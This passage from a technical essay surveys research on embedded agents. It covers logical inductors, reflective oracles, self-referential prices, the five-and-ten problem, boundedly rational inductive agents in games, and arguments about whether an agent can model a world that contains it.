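Mercier and colleagues do not discuss logical induction, but their results apply to its limiting probabilities. These respect all the consequences of Peano arithmetic, so by the 2026 theorem they can't be computable. Mercier and colleagues also show that some probabilities of this kind are limit-computable and that, in their classification, none are easier to compute. A logical inductor's limiting probabilities are limit-computable, so they are as easy to compute as that classification allows.

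They do not think this level is good enough. Nobody can even tell whether an estimate of a limit-computable probability is too high or too low. For finite beings, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile." They contrast this with statistics, where people rely on long-run results because they often know how fast the errors shrink.

The criticism applies to an inductor's price for any single sentence, since there is no computable bound on how long the price takes to settle. It is less damaging to the inductor's beliefs as a whole. Many limit-computable methods give useless estimates before they converge, but the logical induction criterion limits what any efficient trader can gain from an inductor's mistakes over its entire history. The 2026 theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only probabilities that already respect every theorem, and the inductor's daily prices never have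 to. Mercier and colleagues conclude by asking for a computable probability function that learns logic as it goes, and they suggest allowing "impossible worlds", which contain undiscovered contradictions. Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds of this kind to value a trader's shares, in the form of truth assignments.

The 2026 paper also helps to explain why logical inductors violate a condition that the logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964. The condition is that a reasoner who has seen every instance of a general claim hold should become certain of the claim. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, a logical inductor's probability that no contradiction has a proof of up to n symbols approaches 1 for every n, but its probability that there is no contradiction at all does not.

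Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable process can satisfy Gaifman's condition and also be coherent in the limit. Mercier and colleagues show that any coherent probabilities satisfying the condition must give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, so it is even harder to compute than the halting problem. Any reasoner whose beliefs a program can approach in the limit must therefore remain uncertain about some general claims.

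### Did reflective oracles motivate this work?

Jessica Taylor and Nate Soares worked on both reflective oracles and logical induction, and *Logical Induction* thanks Fallenstein, Christiano and Jan Leike, the first author of the 2016 grain of truth paper, for comments and discussions. This overlap and the dates are consistent with a history in which researchers built reflective oracles in 2015, saw that they required logical omniscience, and developed logical induction in 2016 to do without it, but they don't establish that history.

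"Logical Induction" traces its subject back to Jacob Bernoulli and George Boole. It credits Good with recognising in 1950 that coherent probabilities require logical omniscience, and Gaifman with defining coherence for logical sentences in 1964. It also discusses a 1967 article in which the philosopher Ian Hacking tried to weaken the Dutch book argument, and describes his approach as similar in spirit to its own. It cites none of the papers that introduced reflective oracles or applied them to AIXI and the grain of truth problem.

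The more recent work that *Logical Induction* builds on also began before reflective oracles. The paper takes its framework from Abram Demski's 2012 work on prior probabilities for logical sentences. In 2013, Hutter and colleagues proposed a probability distribution over such sentences, and Demski and Will Sawin showed that no computable process approximates it. Christiano wrote a technical report on reasoners without logical omniscience in 2014, a year before he and his colleagues published *Reflective Oracles*. In 2016, Garrabrant and various colleagues wrote three papers on partial versions of the problem, one of them with Fallenstein.

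Fallenstein and colleagues cite a 2004 article by Gaifman about assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements with limited resources, and in their 2015 talk they acknowledged that real predictors will have to be uncertain about mathematics. So people who worked on reflective oracles knew what the model left out, and some of them were working on the missing part at the same time. This makes logical uncertainty a parallel programme with many of the same members, but it does not show that dissatisfaction with the oracle started the programme or led to the 2016 criterion.

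Garrabrant and colleagues connect their work to game theory, the oracle's main application, without mentioning the oracle. They expect that logical inductors can already replace logically omniscient reasoners in formal models, including game-theoretic ones. The paper has no theorem about games to support this. A logical inductor also only assigns probabilities, so an agent would still need a rule for using them to choose.

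## Self-reference and choice for bounded reasoners, 2016 to 2023

A logical inductor that replaced the oracle in a model of embedded agents would have to assign probabilities to statements about itself. Its algorithm is a program, so the sentences of arithmetic include sentences about the probabilities it assigns, and some of these have the same structure as the liar machine.

### A sentence about its own price

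For each day n, let χ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". A standard construction due to Gödel lets a sentence of arithmetic refer to itself. A share in χ pays $1 if χ is true and nothing if it is false, so the share pays $1 if its price on day n is 70 cents and is worthless if that price is 90 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χ on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows, and that the same holds for any other threshold between $0 and $1.

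Most of this follows from the usual argument about traders. If the price were below 75 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the proof that χ is true, collect a profit of at least 25 cents, and start again. If the price were above 85 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could repeatedly sell worthless shares for at least 85 cents each. The argument works for any margin around 80 cents, however small.

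Within the margin, χ is still either true or false on each day, because the price is either below 80 cents or not. If the price were always slightly below 80 cents, a trader could buy every day and gain about 20 cents each time. If it were always slightly above, a trader could sell every day and gain about 80 cents each time. Both opportunities disappear only if the price is below 80 cents on about four days out of five, since someone who buys every day then gains 20 cents four times and loses 80 cents once. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to 80 per cent, and that there is no efficient way to detect a bias in the prices. A trader also can't profit by checking whether the price is below 80 cents, because its orders have to vary continuously with prices and so can't switch from buying to selling exactly at 80 cents.

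The liar machine with a threshold of 0.8 outputs 1 with probability 0.8 under every reflective oracle, so the two theories agree on the number. They differ in the source of the uncertainty. The oracle tosses a biased coin, and nothing determines the answer before the toss. The inductor is deterministic, and anyone who runs its algorithm to enough decimal places can find out whether χ is true on a given day. The uncertainty comes only from the traders, which lack the time or precision to do this. Both theories avoid contradiction by denying their users exact access to the boundary. The inductor's method is more plausible for an embedded agent because it needs neither an uncomputable device nor a source of perfect randomness. But it works only in the limit, while the oracle is right about the liar machine from the start.

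### Beliefs about its own beliefs

An inductor also learns what its other prices are. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any list of sentences that a program can write down quickly. For the nth sentence, the claim might be "its price on day n is between 60 and 70 cents". As n grows, the inductor's price for this claim on day n approaches $1 on days when the claim is true and $0 on days when it is false. The guarantee excludes days when the sentence's price is very close to 60 or 70 cents, but this margin shrinks to zero as n grows. It also doesn't ensure that the price of any single claim is accurate, because the inductor may not yet have learned how that claim relates to its own algorithm.

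Prices on later days are harder to predict, but today's price approaches the inductor's expected value for a later price. If a sentence were priced at 50 cents today and its expected price next month were 60 cents, a trader could profit by buying now and selling then. Bayesians have the same property, so a detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer already believes it today.

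*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the 2016 paper, points out that a reasoner can have this property and still have no confidence in its future judgement. Suppose a reasoner gives φ a probability of 50 per cent and is sure that its later self will work out whether φ is true and then believe the opposite. Its expected future probability for φ is also 50 per cent, but it would be foolish to rely on its later self.

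Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result, called self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor learned that it would later give φ a probability above 95 per cent, it would give φ at least 95 per cent now, even if it currently considers φ unlikely. Because of self-referential sentences like χ, the theorem covers only information of limited precision about future probabilities. For example, let φ be "on a certain future day, my probability for this sentence will be below 50 per cent". An inductor that learns that this probability will be exactly 50 per cent should conclude that φ is false. If it learns only that the probability will be extremely close to 50 per cent, it should give φ a probability of about 50 per cent.

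Formal logic does not allow even this much self-trust, because a consistent theory of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency and so can't prove that everything it proves is true. An embedded agent that breaks off a calculation and resumes it later needs a reason to act on the result, and self-trust provides one. The agent in the 2015 model doesn't need self-trust, because the oracle leaves it nothing to calculate.

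### Several stable prices

The liar sentence has only one stable price. Let σ be the sentence "the price of this sentence today is above 50 cents". A price close to $1 makes σ true, and a price close to $0 makes it false, so either price is right. No trader can profit from either pattern, so the criterion allows both.

The price can also stay near 50 cents forever. If the traders as a group would buy at every price close to 50 cents, a price slightly below 50 cents makes σ false, and they lose money. If they would sell at every such price, a price slightly above 50 cents makes σ true, and they also lose money. Otherwise, because their total orders vary continuously with the price, there is a price close to 50 cents at which they don't trade. The possible limits for σ are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1, the same three probabilities that reflective oracles allow for the machine that repeats the oracle's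 answer about itself.

A share that pays exactly its own price on the day is an even more permissive case, because every price from $0 to $1 is correct. Nobody can gain or lose by trading it.

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues describe settles on particular prices, but the order in which it lists the traders determines how much money each has to trade with, and a different order can lead to a different stable price. Leike and colleagues' construction of a reflective oracle similarly depends on the order in which a program tries possible answers. Replacing the oracle with a computable reasoner therefore moves the arbitrariness into each agent's code, where another agent could in principle inspect it, but doesn't remove it.

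Alex Appel's 2018 forum post *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* examines a repeated game in which each player uses its own logical inductor to predict the others' moves. Each player takes the action with the highest expected payoff, except on a vanishing fraction of days, when it explores by trying another action.

A correlated equilibrium generalises a Nash equilibrium by letting the players' moves depend on a shared signal, such as a traffic light. A driver who sees green expects the crossing traffic to stop, so it is best for her to go, and a driver who sees red expects it to go, so it is best for her to wait. Appel argues that if the inductors are of similar strength, the long-run frequencies of their joint moves form a correlated equilibrium of the single game. The proof adapts a 1997 result about players whose predictions are well calibrated. On each day that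 a player chooses heads, for example, heads is the best reply to her prediction, so it is also the best reply to the average of her predictions over all those days. Because her predictions are calibrated, that average matches how her opponents actually played on those days, so heads was the best reply to what they did.

The argument needs a further assumption, that in the limit a player's own move tells her nothing about the others' moves. This assumption fails against a much stronger opponent. Appel's example is a version of Matching Pennies in which an inductor tries to differ from an opponent that can calculate the inductor's preferred move but can't foresee its exploration. If both play heads, the inductor gets a tiny payoff. It can differ from the opponent only on the rare days when it explores, so it learns to play heads almost every day for the tiny payoff. This is not a correlated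 equilibrium, because the inductor would do much better by playing tails against an opponent that always plays heads. A commenter asked whether anyone could prove the assumption in a nontrivial case, such as two identical players.

Appel's other example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The first driver's inductor includes a rich trader whose bets make swerving look bad on even-numbered days, and the second driver's includes a similar trader for odd-numbered days. The first driver therefore goes straight on even days and the second on odd days. Each learns the other's pattern and swerves when the other goes straight. The pattern probably continues after the rich traders run out of money, because a driver who explores by going straight on the other's day crashes. These alternating frequencies match none of the three Nash equilibria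 of the single game, though alternating is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Appel admits that the example is contrived and that there is no proof that it works.

These players don't share an oracle, and if the sketch is right, they learn to coordinate by observing each other's actions. This is a considerable improvement on agents whose shared oracle already determines the outcome of every game. But the outcome in Chicken still depends on which traders happened to start with more wealth.

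### Untaken actions

The players in these games need to explore because the simplest way to choose with a logical inductor can fail even for an agent acting alone. An agent using this method estimates its payoff conditional on each action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In ordinary probability theory, the probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. If the agent already knows that it will not take an action, this ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

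The five-and-ten problem shows that more than a division by zero is involved. The proof-searching agent that Demski and Garrabrant describe takes the $5 because it can prove that taking the $10 would get it $0. To see why, let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". If P has a proof, an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the $5. Both halves of P are then true, the second because the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent can carry out this reasoning in its own logic, so it can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, any theory that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. P therefore has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

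Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that a logical inductor can make the same mistake even though it doesn't rely on proofs. Suppose an agent chooses every day between the $5, worth 0.5, and the $10, worth 1, and takes whichever bill its inductor expects to be worth more, given that it takes it. One trader starts with most of the money in the market, and bets that the $5 will be worth 0.5 if taken and that the $10 will be worth almost nothing if taken. The agent takes the $5. The first bet was accurate and the second is void because its condition was not met, so the trader loses nothing and makes the same bets the next day. No other trader has enough money to change the prices. The agent takes the $5 forever, and its inductor still meets the logical induction criterion, because nobody can make money by correcting the price of a bet whose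 condition is never met.

A natural fix is to make the agent explore by taking a bill whenever its probability of taking that bill falls below some small ε. The rich trader then loses money on its false bets, and the agent learns to take the $10 on all but a fraction of about ε of the days. However, an agent that makes many decisions may do something disastrous while exploring. Garrabrant thinks it is a more serious problem that an action taken to explore can have different consequences from the same action taken on purpose, because others may not be able to predict the exploratory action.

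To show this, Garrabrant adds a reward for being predictable. The agent's utility is now

(amount taken + 100 × its own probability of taking the $5) / 1000.

An agent that reliably takes the $5, and knows it, gets 0.105, while one that reliably takes the $10 gets only 0.01. But on any given day the probability in the formula is already fixed, and the inductor doesn't know whether the agent is about to explore. Exploring therefore teaches the agent that taking the $10 is always worth 0.005 more than taking the $5, and it ends up taking the $10 almost every day. For a similar reason, such an agent learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. The opponent doesn't expect the agent's exploratory defections, so they do better than cooperating. By the time the opponent has learned to expect defection, the agent is defecting regularly.

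A commenter on Garrabrant's post noted that agents with a halting oracle don't need to explore, and suggested that the problem is in the approximation, not the ideal it approximates. This answer works if the agent can prove what each action would lead to, but not if it can't. The simple example was meant to represent the second case, which is the usual one for embedded agents.

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns information that an agent would have been better off not using. The agent knows how a fair coin landed, but a predictor that is otherwise much more powerful does not. The agent again takes $5 or $10, but if the coin landed heads, it also gets a large reward if the predictor expects it would have taken the $5 after tails. The best policy is to take the $10 after heads and the $5 after tails, which gives utilities of 0.11 and 0.005, or 0.0575 on average. But an agent that has seen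 heads can't change what it would have done after tails, and one that has seen tails has no reward to win, so the agent takes the $10 in both cases and gets 0.01.

A poker player who bets only with good cards soon gives her hand away, so she has to bet with some bad hands too. A Bayesian can handle this problem with updateless decision theory, which chooses a complete policy using the probabilities the agent had before it learned anything. Garrabrant says nobody knows how to do this with a logical inductor, whose beliefs don't come from an initial set of probabilities it could return to. Before the coin lands, an inductor-based agent might prefer to replace itself with an agent that chooses differently, which is a bad sign for a theory of agents that can change their own code.

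### Promises and tests

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer avoid asking what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a finite list of options. For each decision, it picks one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory defines no reward for the options the agent didn't pick.

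One of Oesterheld and colleagues' reasons is a decision problem built like the liar paradox. An agent can take a certain reward of 1/2, or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program would take the certain reward in this problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knows the value of both options cannot choose the better one, because taking the certain reward makes the other option worth 1, and taking the other option makes it worth 0. An agent with a reflective oracle would randomise so that the two options looked equally good. Oesterheld and colleagues instead note that the second option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so an agent that learns from the rewards it has received should learn to avoid it.

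In each round, the agent chooses an option and also estimates the reward it will get. A hypothesis does much the same, recommending an option and promising a reward. For example, a hypothesis might recommend the $10 bill every time and promise a reward of 1. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, has to satisfy two conditions:

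- in the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average;
- if it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must also have tested it by following its recommendations, and the hypothesis's total shortfall in these tests (the rewards it promised minus the rewards it delivered) must grow without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

An agent could meet the first condition just by always estimating 0. The second condition prevents this, because an agent with low estimates would be rejecting hypotheses whose promises prove accurate.

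Suppose that in round t the agent can take a known amount x, which varies from round to round, or bet on the 2^t-th binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. Assume that the agent can't predict these digits better than chance. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly x. It never falls short, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must be at least x from some point on. A second hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis's shortfall can't grow, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. Similar hypotheses with promises closer to 0.5 raise this lower bound to 0.5 in the limit. The agent must therefore estimate at least the larger of x and 0.5, and by the first condition it must actually earn that much on average. It can do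 so only if, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, it bets on the digit when x is below 0.5 and takes the known amount when x is above 0.5.

The same reasoning solves the repeated five-and-ten problem. The hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises a reward of 1 is always right, so the agent has to raise its estimate to 1 and take the $10 in nearly every round. Garrabrant's rich trader could keep the agent from taking the $10 by making it look bad, without losing any money. In a BRIA, however, a hypothesis can influence the agent only by promising more than the others do, and the agent tests high promises.

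Promises also protect the agent from unfair comparisons between policies. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine an agent that chooses from a set of numbers and receives the number it picks as its reward. One policy picks the largest number, and another picks the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one. An agent that compares only average rewards may prefer the second policy if it tries the first mainly in rounds where every number is small. But if a hypothesis recommends the largest number and promises exactly that reward, the agent always receives what was promised, whichever rounds it tests the hypothesis in.

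### How to build such an agent

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all the money it has if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses money and can no longer win.

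Each hypothesis also gets an allowance in every round, so that it can always try again. In one version, the ith hypothesis gets 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so one that loses auctions infinitely often despite its high promises must have lost unlimited amounts in tests. But the combined allowance for all the hypotheses shrinks quickly from round to round, and adds up to less than 24 over the first million rounds. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed this sum, so its average overestimate goes to zero.

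If all the hypotheses run within some time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time than that, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. The extra time is necessary. If a BRIA ran within the limit, another program within the limit could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever its own estimate was below 1, but could never test it, because it would never choose the recommended option. A BRIA therefore can't be one of its own hypotheses, whereas a Bayesian with a reflective oracle can.

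Its guarantees are correspondingly modest. If in every round the agent can quickly identify an option that yields at least a known minimum reward when chosen, its long-run average reward will be at least the average of those minimums. The agent therefore learns to take the certain reward of 1/2 in the decision problem that offers it. A similar theorem covers options whose rewards look random to the agent, like the digits of π. Both theorems can hold even if no hypothesis describes the world correctly, as long as some hypothesis predicts high rewards for options that do yield at least that much on average.

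The theory considers only what happens when the agent takes an option, so a BRIA generally agrees with evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize that sits beside the box. A BRIA learns to leave the smaller prize because it finds the large one whenever it does. The same would happen in Garrabrant's problem with the reward for predictability, only if the predictor can foresee the agent's tests.

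Oesterheld and colleagues also reject regret minimisation, a common standard in learning theory. Regret is the gap between what an agent earned and what the best option would have earned. In one of their problems, the first option is worth 1/4 + p/2, where p is the agent's probability of choosing it, and the second is always worth p/4 more than the first. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes the second has no regret but earns only 0.25.

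The theory requires the agent to do well only in the current round, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. It also doesn't remove the danger of exploration. If a hypothesis predicts a high reward for a harmful action, the agent has to keep testing it, though less and less often. These tests don't affect an average over infinitely many rounds, but a single test could destroy a robot before the long-run guarantees apply.

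### Two such agents in a game

A player's maximin payoff is the most she can guarantee herself by a fixed move, whatever the other player does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than this, some pair of BRIAs playing each other repeatedly can approach it as closely as desired. Conversely, any BRIA that considers at least the simplest hypotheses ends up averaging at least its maximin payoff.

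In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a player can guarantee the maximin payoff of 0.25 by defecting, and mutual cooperation gives each player 0.75. Unlike two agents of the 2015 kind, two BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate almost always, even though each cares only about the current round.

Oesterheld and colleagues consider this result compelling, but their proof shows that it depends heavily on when the players test hypotheses. Suppose both players cooperate in nearly every round and estimate a reward of 0.7. To reject a hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 0.9, each player has to test it. In the proof, the players use joint randomisation to pick a few rounds for testing, and whenever one player tests a hypothesis, the other makes the move that hurts the tester most. The other player therefore defects whenever defection is tested, and the tester receives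 0.25, which is 0.65 less than predicted. If a player instead tested the hypothesis at times unrelated to the other's moves, the other would nearly always cooperate and the tester would receive 1. The hypothesis would then pass its tests, and the player would have to start defecting.

The cooperating players therefore never learn what they would get by defecting against a cooperator, much as Garrabrant's agent never learns what the $10 is worth. Their joint randomisation also partly replaces the shared oracle of the earlier theory. The theorem does not require a grain of truth, so it holds for any two sets of hypotheses, even sets that contain no accurate model of the other player. But it permits far more outcomes than a reflective oracle, which can select only Nash equilibria.

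## An agent as powerful as its world, 2018 to 2019

Logical inductors, BRIAs and AIXI are all more powerful than anything they consider. A logical inductor needs more computing time than any of the traders it guards against, a BRIA needs more than any of the hypotheses it tests, and AIXI is uncomputable even though all its hypotheses are computable. An agent with a reflective oracle is an exception because it belongs to the class of machines it reasons about. But a real agent is a small part of its world, so a model that makes the agent as powerful as its world still overstates the agent's power.

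Demski and Garrabrant's survey first appeared in 2018 as a series of illustrated posts. Its chapter *Embedded World-Models* presents reflective oracles as the answer to a problem in game theory. A single learner can be larger than the world it studies, but players who all reason about each other can't each be larger than a world that contains the others. Game theorists avoid this problem by dividing the world into players and everything else, which Demski and Garrabrant consider almost as bad as dualism. Reflective oracles make the division unnecessary, and Demski and Garrabrant credit them with "a very general solution" to the grain of truth problem.

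Demski and Garrabrant add that models built on the oracle still have several major limitations, but they name only one, which is that the agents need unlimited processing power and so know every consequence of their beliefs (or at least of every computation that finishes). Another limitation follows from an argument about size at the start of the chapter, although they make that argument about AIXI and do not apply it to the oracle.

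### The argument from size

An agent larger than its world can model that world exactly and work out the consequences of every course of action. If it is unsure which world it is in, it can model all the possibilities at once. The Bayesian ideal requires all of this, and Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent can't do any of it in a straightforward way.

They argue that because the agent is part of the world, a complete model of the world must include every detail of the agent, even the memory that stores the model. Suppose a robot has 1,000 bits of memory and the room around it has another 9,000 bits of state. A complete record of both takes 10,000 bits, ten times what the robot can store.

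A Bayesian agent needs all the rival models as well as the accurate one, because it starts with all of them and rules out the rivals as evidence comes in. AIXI can do this only because it is outside its world and, as Demski and Garrabrant stress, much bigger than that world.

A simplified version of AIXI needs far more computation than any hypothesis it considers. Suppose the agent considers every 30-bit program and runs each for up to 1,000 steps. There are about a billion such programs, so the agent needs about a trillion steps to make one prediction. If its world contains a copy of itself, a hypothesis describing that world would have to reproduce a trillion-step calculation in a thousand steps. Raising the time limit doesn't help, because the agent still needs about a billion times as many steps as it allows each hypothesis.

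Fallenstein and colleagues said in their 2015 talk that a predictor seems to need more computing power than the environment it predicts. A reflective oracle removes this obstacle, since one query is enough to predict any machine that uses the same oracle. Wyeth and Hutter therefore place reflective AIXI, the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, at the same level of uncomputability as the environments it considers. But the oracle achieves this equality by increasing the environments' computing power rather than reducing the agent's.

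"Level" here means what a machine can compute, however long it takes. The theory can't represent an agent that has a thousandth of its world's computing power. The model can include simple agents, such as one that plays Tit for Tat. It can't include a weak agent that reasons well about a much stronger one, because any agent that queries the oracle already has the exact probabilities of everyone's actions.

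A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* gave a reason to think relative size matters, citing Conant and Ashby's theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The commenter concluded that an agent will act suboptimally unless its model matches the world part for part. The theorem doesn't support so strong a conclusion. According to the paper the commenter quotes, the regulator's behaviour has to represent the obstacles it deals with, which may take very little detail. A thermostat can keep a house warm by distinguishing two conditions, too cold and warm enough. The size argument is therefore an objection to the Bayesian ideal, which requires complete models, but it doesn't show that small agents must act badly.

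### Description, memory and computing power

A part can often model the whole if we measure size by length of description. A few lines of code can specify a cellular automaton with a simple starting pattern and a billion billion cells. Demski and Garrabrant accept this, writing that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. The agent in their five-and-ten problem even has the complete source code of a world that contains it.

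Not every world has a short description. If the starting conditions are random, listing them is usually the shortest way to specify them, because there are far fewer short programs than possible starting conditions. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string. Another commenter on *Embedded World-Models* pointed out that real photographs and sound recordings don't look like random noise, because the universe has a lot of structure. This is encouraging for embedded agents, but it is a fact about our universe and doesn't follow from a theory of agents.

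If we mean memory, the argument holds for a complete record of the world's present state. The robot's memory has 2^1,000 possible states, and the robot and room together have 2^10,000, so the robot has too few memory states to have a different one for each state of the world. But the robot rarely needs a complete record. For example, in a row of cells where each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, the colour of one cell 20 steps from now depends on the current colours of at most 41 cells, however long the row is.

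In lazy evaluation, a program calculates part of a structure only when that part is needed. The forum user johnswentworth applied the idea to embedded agents in a discussion of adamShimi's post *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020). A person's model of the world has to contain a model of that person, and therefore a copy of itself. This is possible if the person, who is too small to expand the whole model, never does so. The interesting questions are then which queries she can answer from the model and how quickly.

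The argument is strongest for computing power. If a robot could calculate by noon exactly what it will do at one o'clock, it could read the result and do something else. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by giving probabilities, but it answers at once, however long the machine in the question would run. A robot without an oracle has to do the calculation itself, and it can take only a fraction of the steps that its world takes. It can still predict processes that have a shortcut, as astronomers do when they calculate eclipses centuries ahead. But its world may contain other reasoners, whose calculations may have no shortcut.

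*World-models containing self-models*, a forum post, describes self-modelling as a problem for uncomputable agents like AIXI that reflective oracles largely solve. It argues that computable agents seem able to learn models of themselves along with the rest of the world. This is plausible for rough models, since a robot can learn that it usually recharges at six. But the cut-down AIXI shows why a detailed model is harder to use, since a thousand-step hypothesis can't in general reproduce the trillion-step calculation behind the agent's decision.

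### Whether a part has to be smaller

In the 2020 post, adamShimi had put the size argument in its simplest form. The post argued that no model can be exact, because a perfect model would have to represent itself, that representation would have to represent itself, and so on without end. Vladimir Nesov objected that this reasoning would also rule out quines, programs that have access to their own source code. Nesov also argued that a part need not be smaller than the whole, since two programs can behave identically even when one is far longer.

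Suppose an agent program A′ has 100 lines and the world program W, which contains A′, has 1,000. An equivalent agent program A might have 5,000 lines, including a complete listing of W. A′ can't contain that listing, because W contains A′, but A can, and W then exactly describes a world where the agent behaves just as A does. Nesov asked whether the world or the agent is smaller in such a case.

In reply, adamShimi quoted the passage in *Embedded World-Models* that says an agent can't fit inside its own head. Nesov called the passage sloppy but granted that its qualification, "in every detail", matters. In the example, if the robot physically stores A, a complete description of its memory must include all 5,000 lines of A, but W includes only the 100 lines of A′. W is then right about everything the robot does but wrong about what its memory contains. The size argument therefore rules out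 a model that is exact down to the last bit, but not one that only makes exact predictions.

This weakens the case that realizability must fail for an embedded agent. If the world has a short enough description, the agent's hypotheses can include one that would predict every observation correctly. But the agent may still be unable to work out what that hypothesis predicts. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a reasoner who doesn't know the consequences of a belief doesn't know how much credit to give it when an observation comes in. So the agent may never learn that this hypothesis is right.

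### Whether reflective AIXI is embedded

A similar dispute arose in the comments on a November 2018 essay by nostalgebraist, who argued that theories of ideal rationality get their content from a level above the agents they are used to judge. A commenter replied that a world with uncomputable parts can contain agents like AIXI. On this view, the essay showed only that AIXI is a poor model of agents with limited resources, whether or not they are embedded.

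nostalgebraist answered that this moves the problem up a level. AIXI considers only computable strategies, so in a world where uncomputable ones are available it is no longer optimal. A rule that searched the uncomputable strategies as well would be a different and more powerful rule than AIXI. The climb might end at some level where the best rule is among the strategies it searches, but nostalgebraist doubted that this would matter for the world we live in. The commenter then pointed to the work on reflective oracles, where the climb does end. Agents that use the oracle converge to a Nash equilibrium against each other, and no higher level is necessary.

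nostalgebraist had taken the papers on reflective oracles to be about game theory, and now accepted that reflective AIXI is embedded in a true and important sense. But *Embedded World-Models* describes embedded agents as non-Bayesian and says that they need "resource-limited, logically uncertain updates". Neither description fits reflective AIXI. nostalgebraist wanted the authors to clarify this, and suggested that "a theory of rationality for embedded agents" could mean two different things. It could be a theory about agents as powerful as the ideal it describes, or one that also has consequences for agents of arbitrarily low power. Reflective AIXI explains why reflective AIXI is well designed, but it can't explain why a real robot is or isn't.

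This distinction is more useful than deciding what "embedded" means, because people can work on the two kinds of theory separately. Wyeth did so in 2025 by asking how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act. Some problems remain in that setting, such as radiation corrupting a robot's memory.

Wyeth also doubted that the question has a single answer. One way to define an unbounded agent is to give a bounded agent and its world more and more computing power, but the result may depend on how fast each one's power grows. An agent that always has a thousandth of its world's power may never be able to simulate that world, even when both are enormous, while an agent whose power grows faster than the world's may eventually be able to. A reflective oracle makes the two equally powerful from the start, so it can't be used to study an agent that remains less powerful than its world.

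### A difference in kind

Demski and Garrabrant object to assuming unlimited computing power because embedded agents face problems that a closer approximation to AIXI would not solve. They think we can learn something from AIXI about agents that approximately update on the evidence, using hypotheses that are approximately good enough, but that these other problems are "different in kind". They are not objecting that AIXI is impractical to run, since their own answers don't need to be runnable either.

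One such problem is choosing between levels of description. An engineer planning a road thinks about cars and junctions, and studies the chemistry of the asphalt only if the surface keeps cracking. The engineer has to know when to switch to the more accurate model and how to translate between the two, which may contradict each other. An agent that can query the oracle about the most detailed model doesn't need any other.

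Another is the invention of new hypotheses. Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses the reasoner already has. A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay argued that a bounded version would need further rules for adding and removing hypotheses. A reasoner could then explain that she had given an idea a low probability because she hadn't thought of it. The oracle-based Bayesian can't be in this position, because its hypotheses include every oracle machine from the start. It also has no use for calculators and scratchpads, which Wyeth notes can extend a limited agent's computing power.

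These cases support Demski and Garrabrant's point. As with the mathematician and her large number, the agent with an oracle has no method that a limited agent could approximate.

### What it costs to bound the oracle

If unlimited power is the problem, a limited oracle is the obvious remedy. The finite sets of queries that Fallenstein and colleagues turned into games in 2015 provide one. For n queries about machines that each call the oracle at most B times, the game has n(2B + 1) players, each with two moves.

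As in the three-player game for the machine S, each query has a main player, whose probability of choosing 1 becomes the probability that the oracle answers 1. In general, this player's payoff is the query's threshold if it chooses 0 and, on average, the machine's probability of outputting 1 if it chooses 1.

The game needs extra players because the oracle randomises afresh for every call. Suppose a machine asks the oracle about itself twice and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². A single player makes only one choice, which can't provide two independent answers. Each main player therefore has B copies, where B is the maximum number of calls per query, and each copy has an opponent whose payoffs force the copy to choose 1 with the same probability as the original. Ten queries with at most three calls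 each need 10 main players, 30 copies and 30 opponents, a total of 70 players.

Any method for finding Nash equilibria will therefore find answers to these queries without an uncomputable device. The answers may involve irrational probabilities, however. If the threshold for the machine that asks twice is 1/2, the only consistent possibility is x² = 1/2, so the oracle has to answer 1 with probability 1/√2, or about 0.707.

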